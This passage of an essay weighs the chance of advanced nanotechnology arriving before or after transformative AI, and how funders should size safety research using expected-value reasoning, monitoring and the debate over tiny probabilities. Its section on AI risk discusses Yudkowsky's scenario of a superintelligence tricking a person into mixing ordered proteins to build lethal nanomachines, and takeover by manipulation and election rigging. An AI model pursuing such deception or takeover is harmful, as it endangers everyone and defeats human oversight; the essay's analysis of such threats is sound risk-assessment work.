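For technology to grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to keep growing at 40% a year, ten times its normal 4%, to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Over ten years, this growth multiplies research effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative forecast for AI is a ten-million-fold increase over the same period.

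Research also needs laboratories and people to run experiments, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical resources a weight of 0.3. If physical resources didn't grow at all, thinking would have to increase by a factor of 620^(1/0.7), or roughly 10,000, which is still far below ten million.

This version of the model assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a less favourable version, in which additional researchers eventually can do almost nothing useful except wait for experiments that must run one after another. The ten-million-fold increase then speeds up progress by only a little more than ten times. They concede that the case is no longer clear, especially once they allow for ideas getting harder to find.

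Their conclusion is also about the average across all fields. They point out that a century of progress could happen in a decade with none in medicine or particle physics, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects advanced fast enough. Nanotechnology could also make no progress in that decade, so someone can accept their whole argument and still give Snodin's last input a low value.

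MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to help with some of the work of developing nanotechnology. AI systems could reuse old data, combine expertise from many fields, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into planning the most informative experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that nanotechnology might grow out of synthetic biology, as researchers learn to build the ribosome's machinery from scratch and then to make increasingly unnatural organisms. Snodin considered that route less plausible than the soft route.

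### What happened when physicists tried diamond

In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a physicist who simulates materials, investigated how far the Nanofactory Collaboration had got. The project, led by Freitas and Merkle, planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, all its listed publications were theoretical or computational, and Moriarty's group at Nottingham was the only one doing experiments.

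Moriarty told titotal that his group had spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images. The main difficulty was the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can usually restore a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pushing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. They gave up on diamond and turned to silicon, where they used the tip to flip a tiny mechanical switch.

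Meanwhile, the theorists had been simulating a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In one set of simulations, the best version failed four times out of five. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the tool worked every time, which titotal found hard to believe. Neither result was much use to an experimental group that couldn't see the surface clearly enough to tell whether a placement had worked.

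This history suggests two reasons why a very intelligent AI might still be slow. The first is that calculation can't replace most experiments. Nobody can solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large group of atoms, and even good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. The amount of computation the most common method needs rises with roughly the cube of the number of atoms, so going from a thousand atoms to the ten million in one of Drexler's arms would multiply it by a trillion. An AI could save a lot of computation by using this method only for the reacting atoms and faster methods for the rest, but it would then need experiments to show that the faster methods were accurate enough.

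Simulating movement is difficult too. The commenter who gave Snodin odds of 1 in 10,000 wrote that detailed simulations rarely cover more than a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Each operation in Drexler's factory takes up to a microsecond, which is a million picoseconds.

The second reason is that laboratory work is slow. A program learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, while an experimenter has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. If half of the time in a nanotechnology project is laboratory work, AI would have to make that work five times as fast to make the whole project ten times as fast, even if everything else became instantaneous.

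Some of titotal's evidence is now out of date. In 2023 nobody in the project had managed to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, and Moriarty said no one had built even a simple three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe. CBN has since placed carbon pairs on silicon reliably and built on some of them. An AI might have thought of changing the material and redesigning the microscope, as CBN did, but CBN still needed years of laboratory work to make those ideas work.

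### How much faster could nanotechnology go?

In the comments on titotal's article, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the *AI Futures Model*, objected that it missed the main question of what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. He guessed a 50% chance that they could build some kind of very powerful nanofactory, but only 5% that it would be made of diamondoid. titotal thought they would fail, because AIs that relied on people in laboratories would have to work at human speed, and an automated laboratory would itself take more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo replied that people would only have to carry out instructions, and that a government helping the AIs might build the laboratory in a year or two. He said that his 50% was a wild guess and that titotal's numbers looked like wild guesses to him too.

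Kokotajlo and titotal were both at least 95% confident that some self-replicating technology more impressive than bacteria is physically possible, although titotal had no idea how much more impressive. In 2023 they also disagreed about whether superintelligence was likely by 2030, but AI's progress since then has favoured Kokotajlo's view, so their remaining disagreement is mostly about the role of laboratories.

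Applying different speeds to the existing forecasts shows how much this matters. Suppose AI begins to accelerate nanotechnology research in 2030. Snodin's median date, assuming feasibility, is 2110, which is 80 years later. If research went ten times as fast, the median would move to 2038. If it went only twice as fast, the median would be 2070. titotal guessed that Drexler's kind of nanofactory was at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if it was possible at all. At ten times that rate from 2030, the earliest date would be about 2035. The dates calculated from Snodin's median are a little early, because his median already assumes some help from AI.

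AI would probably speed up the soft route more than the hard one. AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had measured, but nobody has a comparable collection for diamondoid machines. Chemists can also make and test billions of folded molecules at once.

Even people who expect very fast progress put nanotechnology late in the sequence. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation between Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, atomically precise manufacturing is the last of three phases of industrial growth, after AI-directed human labour and then machinery that can reproduce itself without people. If this order is right, robots could remove much of the laboratory bottleneck, but only after they have been built.

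If AI arrives around 2030 and advanced nanotechnology is feasible, a 10–40% chance of having the nanotechnology by 2040 seems fair. Snodin's 40% is at the top of this range because it requires research to go close to ten times as fast in a field that depends heavily on experiments. Multiplying the range by an 80% chance of AI and a 50% chance that nanotechnology is feasible gives an overall 4–16% chance of AI-led nanotechnology by 2040.

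### Would nanotechnology bring AI forward?

Advanced nanotechnology could also bring transformative AI forward. Snodin thinks it very plausible that it would do so by making computers cheaper and more powerful, and tentatively guesses that this would happen before the technology affected weapons. Nanotechnology might also allow detailed brain scans that help researchers copy how the brain works.

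This adds very little to the chance of AI by 2040, because it matters only if nanotechnology comes first. The chance of that is 1–2% on Snodin's figures, so the effect can raise the probability of AI by at most one or two percentage points. Better computers also might not save much time. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, even a thousandfold improvement equals only about three years of progress.

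Nanotechnology could matter much more to AI after superintelligence arrives. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) expects a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing quickly and to use better hardware to become even more intelligent. This would affect how powerful AI eventually becomes, but not whether the first superintelligence arrives.

### Which should come first?

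Bostrom argues that it would be safer to develop superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology. If superintelligence is feasible, he thinks, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk at some point. A superintelligence that turned out well could then protect people from the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it without that help and then face superintelligence anyway. He concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

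Suppose superintelligence has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and nanotechnology has a 5% chance if people have to manage it without superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first and removes the risk from nanotechnology, humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding both catastrophes. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance is 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5%.

The conclusion depends on the risk from superintelligence being the same whichever technology comes first. If the years spent on nanotechnology gave researchers time to halve that risk to 5%, the chance of avoiding both catastrophes would be 0.95 × 0.95, or just over 90%, and Bostrom's order would no longer be safer. But nanotechnology might instead shorten the time available by providing better computers, which would strengthen his argument.

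In 2026, the argument is a very weak reason to hurry AI development, because AI is already so far ahead. If nanotechnology has a 2% chance of coming first by 2040 and a 5% chance of then causing a catastrophe, building AI sooner could prevent at most a 0.1% risk during that period. Hurrying would cancel that benefit if it raised the risk from AI from 10% to 10.1%. People could also protect the safer order, in which AI comes first, by not speeding up nanotechnology. Snodin recommends this for other reasons: nanotechnology's effects are very uncertain, faster progress might be hard to reverse, and waiting allows people to learn more.

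The risks from the two technologies could also arrive almost together, a case between Bostrom's two orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that some dangers will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to deal with them. An AI might be good enough to design a nanofactory for a government or company but not trustworthy or powerful enough to protect everyone else from how they used it.

### Does the case for AI risk need nanotechnology?

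Some arguments about AI also describe nanotechnology as a way an AI might kill everyone. The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI. In the scenario from his *AGI ruin* (2022), a superintelligence orders custom-made proteins over the internet and persuades someone who doesn't know their purpose to mix them. The result is a simple nanofactory, which makes tiny machines that spread around the world and kill everyone at once. Yudkowsky called these machines "diamondoid bacteria", and titotal found no sign that anyone had used the phrase before him.

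A scenario that requires both superintelligence and nanotechnology can't be more likely than one that requires only superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks AI has a 10% chance of taking over and would use nanotechnology in a fifth of those cases. The scenario with nanotechnology then has a 2% chance. Someone who counted only that scenario would put the risk of takeover at 2% instead of 10%, or at zero if they also thought nanofactories were impossible.

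Extra detail can also make the rest of the argument seem less credible. *For FAI* (friendly AI), a LessWrong post by a materials scientist, says that references to nanotechnology made the author think of crackpots. The author already accepted that a superhuman AI could take control by manipulating people, rigging elections and planning better than its opponents, so nanotechnology seemed unnecessary. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?* likewise gives "sci-fi" elements as a common reason people don't take AI risk seriously. Yudkowsky's 1999 guess that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 doesn't help the argument's credibility either.

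He answers that the scenario is a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He chose nanotechnology because he thinks detailed analysis has shown that machines powerful enough for the purpose are physically possible. A real superintelligence might find something better, just as a strong chess player will probably beat a beginner with moves the beginner could not have predicted.

This is a good reply to the objection about probability, because the argument no longer depends on one scenario. But a lower bound has to be more secure than the claim it supports. Snodin's figures imply a 30–80% chance that advanced nanotechnology isn't feasible, and even if it is, that is little evidence of how quickly an AI could build it in secret. One commenter on *For FAI*, who had once tried to make a career in the field, thought Drexler had the physics right but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily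 an AI could build such machines went well beyond Drexler's.

A more convincing argument is that a superintelligence would have many possible methods and would need only one to work. If it had five independent methods, each with a 30% chance of working, there would be an 83% chance that at least one worked. The methods are not fully independent, since good security or early detection could defeat several at once, but having many would still improve its chances.

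Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, describes a similar mistake in *ASI existential risk* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He thinks people who find it implausible that AI will escape human control often dismiss existential risk from AI altogether. He sees the underlying danger as the power superintelligence would provide, whoever uses it. A system that understands biology well enough to cure diseases could also help a doomsday cult design a virus, and other people could remove the safeguards one company had added. He also gives the example of mirror bacteria, artificial organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules. Some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise these bacteria.

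Nielsen's reasoning about AI that escapes control also applies to nanotechnology. Someone who finds swarms of tiny killer robots absurd has a reason to reject that one method of causing a catastrophe, but still has to consider engineered viruses and anything else a superintelligence might discover. The best objection he considers is that institutions have usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared and might do so again with AI's help. He replies that this works only if the dangers grow slowly enough for institutions to keep up. This disagreement does not depend on whether nanofactories are possible.

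If advanced nanotechnology were proved impossible, someone who gave AI takeover a 10% chance should lower that estimate only slightly. Removing every case in which the AI would have used nanotechnology would lower it to about 8%, but in many of those cases the AI would have found another way to take over, so the new estimate should be between 8% and 10%.

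## How should the probabilities enter a decision about safety research?

Someone who lowers their estimate of a risk from 10% to 9% will probably keep funding the same research. Whether a probability is high enough to act on depends on what the research costs, how much it would help, and how many people are already doing it.

### The calculation

If research is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the expected value of some extra work is

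value = *p* × *c* × *f* × *S*,

where

- *p* is the chance that the technology arrives in a given period;
- *c* is the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives;
- *f* is the share of that risk that the extra work removes;
- *S* is the stakes, or how much it is worth to avoid the catastrophe.

The work is worth funding if this value is greater than its cost, *K*. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the break-even probability:

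*p*\* = *K* / (*c* × *f* × *S*).

The break-even probability, above which a technology is worth planning for, is lower when the catastrophe would be worse or when safety research would achieve more, so no single cutoff, such as 1%, applies to every technology.

Extra work usually achieves more where few people are already working. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gives a rule for problems whose difficulty is almost completely unknown. If a problem could take a hundred years of one person's work or a hundred thousand, each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it, so one more researcher on a team of a thousand adds about a hundredth as much to that chance as one more on a team of ten.

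The following illustration uses invented figures for an extra $5 million of research.

| | AI | Advanced nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2040 (*p*) | 80% | 2% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives (*c*) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of the risk that the work removes (*f*) | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Stakes (*S*) | $100 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Expected value | $40 million | $100 million |
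| Break-even probability | 10% | 0.1% |

AI is 40 times as likely to arrive as advanced nanotechnology, but the next $5 million does more good in nanotechnology because it removes 100 times as large a share of the risk there. Roughly a thousand times as many people work on AI safety, which would suggest an even larger difference, but the table uses a smaller one because nobody yet knows what kind of work on nanotechnology would help.

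This advantage disappears quickly as people join the smaller field. Under Cotton-Barratt's rule, people are best split so that an extra person would do equal good in either field. If doubling the effort removed the same share of the risk in both, the number of people in each should be proportional to *p* × *c*, which is 4% for AI and 0.1% for nanotechnology. With 1,100 people on AI safety, about 27 should work on nanotechnology. If doubling the effort removed only a tenth as large a share of the risk in nanotechnology as in AI, about three should.

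Cotton-Barratt warns that the conclusions could change a lot if returns diminish at a different rate. The rule also can't hold when almost nobody is working on a problem, because it would imply that the first hour of work is almost infinitely valuable.

The stakes are even harder to estimate. The $100 trillion in the table is a little less than the world economy produces in a year, and someone who counts future generations would use a far larger figure. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such figures are often much too high. One mistake is confusing the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods. Suppose humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction in every century. Research that halves the risk in this century alone raises the chance of surviving ten centuries from 11% to 12%. Halving it in every century would raise the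 chance to 35%, but few research programmes could be expected to do that.

A second mistake is to ignore the other risks humanity would still face. Preventing a nanotechnology disaster saves less of the future if something else is likely to end it soon afterwards. This affects whether any of the research is worth its cost, but it has little effect on which of the two technologies to prioritize, because the same future is at stake in both cases.

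### What the chance of arrival leaves out

The probability *p* covers every future in which the technology arrives, including those in which today's work will be useless by then. This matters a great deal for nanotechnology because it is now most likely to arrive early if AI develops it. Snodin thinks work on nanotechnology strategy would probably be much less useful in that case, though he is not at all confident. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, expresses the same doubt in its profile *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

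We can allow for this by weighting each chance by the share of the work's value that would survive. Suppose advanced nanotechnology has a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 with AI's help and a 0.4% chance of arriving without transformative AI coming first, both within the ranges calculated earlier. If today's work keeps all its value in the second case but only a twentieth in the first, the probability to use in the formula is 0.05 × 10% + 0.4% = 0.9%, less than a tenth of the total chance of arrival. More than half of that 0.9% still comes from futures in which AI arrives first, so it makes sense to choose work that might stay useful after AI arrives, such as rules about who may build a nanofactory.

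Work can also lose value because people do it too early. Ord calls this nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). A researcher who starts decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or approach, or do something that later researchers could do more easily with better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

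Some kinds of work are worth more when they come early:

- *Setting a course.* A field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if someone notices soon.
- *Self-improvement.* People who train early can use their skills for longer.
- *Growth.* An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- *Work that has to be done in sequence.* If each stage depends on the last, adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start.

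Ord thought that early work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. When he wrote, surveys suggested that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. By late 2026 it is much closer, so safety researchers can test their ideas on systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and most of Ord's reasons for delaying direct research on AI no longer apply. They still apply to nanotechnology, but in that field growth, the early work Ord valued most, is also the most dangerous, because recruiting people and attracting attention could speed up the technology.

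It is hard to know how much of the work has to be done in sequence. Snodin thinks that work on nanotechnology strategy is probably at least somewhat sequential, because it takes time to develop the basic concepts and for new people to learn the subject. Ord was less certain about this factor than about the others, and noted that examples from business usually involve delays of only a couple of years. Suppose warning signs appear ten years before the technology, and preparations begin only then. Preparations that take 15 years in sequence would finish five years late, while preparations that take three years would finish in time.

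There will probably be some warning of advanced nanotechnology. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities would surprise someone watching the field closely, unless a government developed the technology in secret. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was.

But a warning is useful only if people can still change the outcome. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) describes this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about it to control it well. Later, people understand it better, but it is hard to restrict because institutions and careers depend on it.

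### Acting now or watching first

Monitoring a technology costs much less than a full research programme and may show whether the programme is necessary. The value of information is how much better we can expect a decision to turn out if we learn a fact before making it.

Suppose a research programme costs $50 million. If nanotechnology arrives within 20 years, the programme will prevent $2 billion of damage, and otherwise it will achieve nothing. The alternative is to spend $2 million on monitoring and start the programme only if there is an alarm. We assume that monitoring detects 90% of early arrivals and gives a false alarm in 10% of the other cases. Because it starts later, the programme then prevents only 80% of the damage. If *p* is the chance of early arrival, the expected net benefits in millions of dollars are:

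- acting now: 2,000*p* − 50;
- monitoring first: 0.9*p* × (1,600 − 50) − 0.1(1 − *p*) × 50 − 2, which simplifies to 1,400*p* − 7.

| Chance of early arrival | Acting now | Monitoring first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | −$44 million | −$3 million | Do neither |
| 5% | $50 million | $63 million | Monitor |
| 50% | $950 million | $693 million | Act now |

With these figures, monitoring is the best choice when the chance is between 0.5% and about 7%. Without that option, a funder should do nothing if the chance were below 2.5%. The cheap first step therefore makes it worth tracking technologies that are too unlikely to justify a full programme.

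The table also shows when information is worth most. At 5%, a funder who could learn immediately and with certainty whether nanotechnology was coming would expect a net benefit of $97.5 million instead of $50 million, a gain of $47.5 million. At 50% the gain is only $25 million, because the funder would probably run the programme anyway, and at 0.3% it is about $6 million.

Monitoring makes sense only if work can start late without losing too much. At a 5% chance, acting now is better if a late start would prevent less than about 66% of the damage. Nanotechnology has looked like a good case for monitoring because people expect its development to be long and visible. But ten years of warning might become one if AI does the research, and progress would be harder to detect if a company stopped publishing. Both possibilities are reasons to do some preparation before warning signs appear.

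For AI, waiting is much harder to justify. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that people are very unlikely to know when transformative AI is coming until it has nearly arrived, when only crude responses will be possible. He also warns governments against believing whichever credible date they prefer, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) adds that money organisations receive now is worth more than the same money in two years, because they need time to hire and expand.

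### Planning for early arrival

If a technology might arrive in five years or in fifty, planning only for the most likely date can be a mistake. If it arrives early, fewer people will have had time to prepare, so each person's work will matter more.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI in 2015, when almost everyone thought that a late arrival was much more likely. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with the same work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years later. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed, supplied estimates, and he used the medians:

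1. Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
2. Work done in 2015 would be 1.5 times as relevant to an early arrival, because people could see more clearly what would help.
3. The late problem would receive ten times as much work in total, so an extra unit of work on the early problem would count for ten times as much.

Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

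The result depends heavily on the third estimate, for which the five answers ranged from 1.4 to 30. With 1.4, early work is worth only about half as much as late work, and with 30 it is worth ten times as much. The calculation also assumes that work done now doesn't attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt therefore tried the opposite assumption, in which a 1% increase in the total work done so far keeps the total 1% higher from then on. In that model, the value of extra work depends only on how likely each arrival is and how much work each problem has already received, not on when the solution is needed. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much work, which makes early work worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as late work. He expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and concluded that neither kind of work was hugely better than the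 other.

He also saw a social reason why people might neglect early arrival. Suppose somebody correctly gives it a 1% chance and spends 20 years preparing for it. In most of the 99% of cases where it doesn't happen, the chance will seem in hindsight to have been close to zero, and the work will look foolish.

AI safety researchers no longer seem to have this problem. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) set up a team in 2025 to work out what it should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams spread their work over different possible dates. Ord thinks that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival, but that specialists may already be focusing on it too much and neglecting projects that take longer to produce results.

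His essay, also published by Forethought, gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. In March 2026 Ord gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book would keep 80% of its value. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a 20% loss would rarely change which one they should choose. Someone who has moved to a 60% chance since the November forecasts should expect the book to keep only 40% of its value. A very good slow project could still be worth doing, but an average one probably wouldn't be.

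Ord adds that AI safety is likely to be more neglected now than later, which makes direct work more valuable now. He thinks that in some cases this matters more than the chance that a slow project finishes too late.

For nanotechnology, planning for early arrival means planning for surprisingly fast progress. Snodin points out that if research sped up gradually over 30 years, the technology would not exist in 20. He suggests asking well-informed people what they would do if they knew advanced nanotechnology was coming in 2032. If they agreed on something useful, people could start immediately or keep the plan in reserve. Asking them seems a good use of a few weeks because it would also show whether anything useful can be done.

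### When the research might do harm

Safety research can do more harm than good if it makes a dangerous technology more likely or brings it sooner. In the first illustration, the $5 million programme removes 0.1% of the risk from nanotechnology. If it also raises the chance that nanotechnology arrives from 2% to 2.002%, the added risk cancels the benefit. In such a small field, a single widely read report could plausibly have that much effect.

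Snodin is therefore wary of publicity, especially publicity about military uses, which might steer research towards weapons. Even a forecast can be dangerous if it lays out the technical steps, because people who want to build the technology could follow them. He suggests that funders could ask researchers to promise not to share their work outside a trusted group without approval. But secrecy has a drawback, since researchers learn a lot from the people trying to build the technology. He also worries that poor early work could put policymakers off the subject for years.

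This assumes that getting nanotechnology sooner would be bad. Umbrello and Baum tested that assumption by weighing the likely effects of APM on different parts of society, which they thought were too uncertain to quantify.

| Area | Likely effect | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Material wealth | Moderate benefit | Cheap goods, although extra wealth does less for people who are already well off |
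| Environment | Very large benefit | Cheap solar power and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air |
| Military | Uncertain, perhaps a benefit | Precision weapons could replace nuclear ones, but terrorists could build powerful arsenals |
| Other surveillance | Unclear | Better detection of dangerous groups, but also better tools for oppressive governments |
| AI | Harm, possibly large | Faster computers could leave people less time to make AI safe |
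| Space travel | Large benefit, but not urgent | Lighter and cheaper equipment |

They leaned towards thinking APM would be beneficial overall, mainly because it might largely solve climate change, which is a large and well-established risk. The risks from terrorists and AI seemed more speculative to them, and APM would be only one influence among many. They stressed that the answer could change if either risk turned out to be large. They also criticised Bostrom's argument that AI should come before nanotechnology, because he assumes that nanotechnology would do more harm than good without AI to guide it.

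Two of the largest effects now look smaller. Solar panels have become much cheaper since 2018 without APM, so APM would add less. And if AI arrives first, nanotechnology can't hasten its arrival. The military effects then matter more. For these, Umbrello and Baum found a large possible benefit and a large possible harm, which might cancel out. For someone concerned mainly with existential risk, the harm probably deserves more weight, because a small group with a nanofactory might cause a disaster from which nobody recovers.

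Uncertainty about whether nanotechnology is good or bad overall is a strong reason not to speed it up or slow it down, but a weaker reason not to do work that would make it safer whenever it arrives. Drexler, for example, suggested to Open Philanthropy that nanofactories could be designed to make only a limited range of products that excludes weapons. Umbrello and Baum conclude that any research programme on atomically precise manufacturing (APM) should go together with work on governing it.

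### What funders and advisers did

In 2015, Open Philanthropy investigated APM to help decide whether the topic deserved more research. It considered four options for a donor. The first was to help scientists agree on whether APM is feasible, but earlier attempts had run into difficulties. The second was funding policy research, which might achieve little until scientists agreed that APM was feasible. The third was funding technical research, which could speed up something dangerous. The fourth, monitoring progress, had the fewest drawbacks, but it could reduce the risk only if it led to action later.

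Drexler knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safe, whereas AI safety already had at least two. In terms of the formula, Open Philanthropy had trouble finding any work for which *f* was clearly above zero. One of its ten questions for further investigation was whether anything useful could be done yet to reduce the risks directly.

Little seems to have come of it. Seven years later, Snodin still considered the investigation the most notable public work on nanotechnology by effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. As far as he knew, he was the only effective altruist spending a significant part of his time on the subject. When Coefficient Giving described its growth in September 2026, it mentioned AI, biosecurity, global health and farm animal welfare, but not nanotechnology.

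Snodin recommended that only two or three people work on the subject, each for at least half their time. Even that would have been an increase, because he estimated that the equivalent of 0 to 0.5 effective altruists had worked on it full time over the previous five years. He thought the number might rise to the equivalent of four full-time people within five years. For a new researcher equally suited to nanotechnology, AI safety, AI governance and biological risks, he would rank nanotechnology slightly below the others, but he expected to find enough people who were better suited to nanotechnology.

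80,000 Hours wanted slightly more. It called for at least two or three people working full time, compared with about one in 2022. But it lists the problem as only "sometimes recommended". It thinks the work may be too early to have any concrete effect and could do harm, and that warning signs will probably leave time to act later.

Far more people work on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalent workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on subjects such as policy. These figures come from team pages and educated guesses, and one commenter argued from past revisions that the true number might be 50–100% higher.

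Funding has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million committed in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders that expect to spend a total of about $1.85 billion that year, although this counts some money twice because funders give to one another. For comparison, the Foresight Institute, the largest of the nanotechnology non-profits in Open Philanthropy's investigation, had revenue of about $814,000 in 2013, and not all of that went to work on risks.

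The difference in spending is much larger than the difference in probability alone would justify, but funders didn't necessarily choose badly. They could find useful things to do about AI, and growing evidence made it look more likely and closer. That raised the value of each extra dollar, while the sixfold growth in Coefficient Giving's spending between 2024 and 2026 should have lowered it.

The case for a large programme on nanotechnology is weaker than it was in 2022, because AI now seems so likely to come first. But increasing the number of people working on it from about one to three still seems worthwhile, mainly to watch for the warning signs and work out which preparations would still be useful after AI arrives. At $250,000 a year each, three people would cost less than 0.1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. What those people could do instead matters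 more than the money, since Coefficient Giving says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. Someone equally suited to AI safety and nanotechnology should therefore probably choose AI safety, but a surface chemist with no interest in machine learning might do more good by monitoring nanotechnology.

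## What if the probability is tiny or cannot be pinned down?

The argument for having a few people work on nanotechnology multiplies a small chance by very large stakes, and several of its numbers are guesses. These problems are separate, since a tiny probability can be easy to calculate, as in a lottery. Nobody can defend a particular figure for the chance of superintelligence by 2030, even though that chance is not tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice.

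### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun and has to talk the philosopher Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. (Yudkowsky had invented the problem two years earlier.) The mugger first offers to come back the next day with more money. Pascal puts the chance of getting back ten times what he gives at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of getting back 2,000 times far lower, because he doubts that the mugger has that much. Raising the offer doesn't help, since larger promises are harder to believe.

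The mugger then says that he has magical powers and can give Pascal any number of extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep whatever promise he makes, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) days, so the expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 days, in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

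Pascal finds the mugger's promises of money less likely as the sums grow, but he gives every promise of magic the same probability, so the mugger can always name a number large enough to persuade him. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of any claim that one person can affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objected that this could penalise claims that are likely enough to take seriously. For example, an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth can affect eight billion lives, but that doesn't make the observation less reliable.

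### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defends fanaticism, a conclusion that most people want to avoid. This is the view that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computers made of positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives, so a fanatic chooses it.

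This seems absurd, but Wilkinson thinks our intuitions about probabilities as small as one in a quadrillion are unreliable, since people misjudge even much larger ones. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

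*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 99.9% as high, and so on. Each trade seems worth taking because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance by only a thousandth. After 693 trades, the chance is about one half. The person makes 50,000 trades, which leaves a chance of less than one in 10²¹, and dies that night.

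Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about the value of gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of something vastly better. A *timid* theory allows someone to refuse one of the devil's trades because no number of extra years could make up for the slightly lower chance. The third kind allows that C might not be better than A, even if C is better than B and B is better than A.

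The obvious way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how valuable an outcome can be. But then how much good we can do depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling. If enough wonderful things had happened long ago in remote galaxies, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Recklessness also has a problem, because a reckless person would give up any guaranteed finite benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite one.

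Later work has made the choice harder. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) finds that the general principles behind two of the main arguments for fanaticism are inconsistent with it, although narrower versions of those principles still support it. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) argues that completely rejecting fanaticism is untenable too. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should accept that some long shots are neither better nor worse than the sure thing.

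### Ignoring small probabilities

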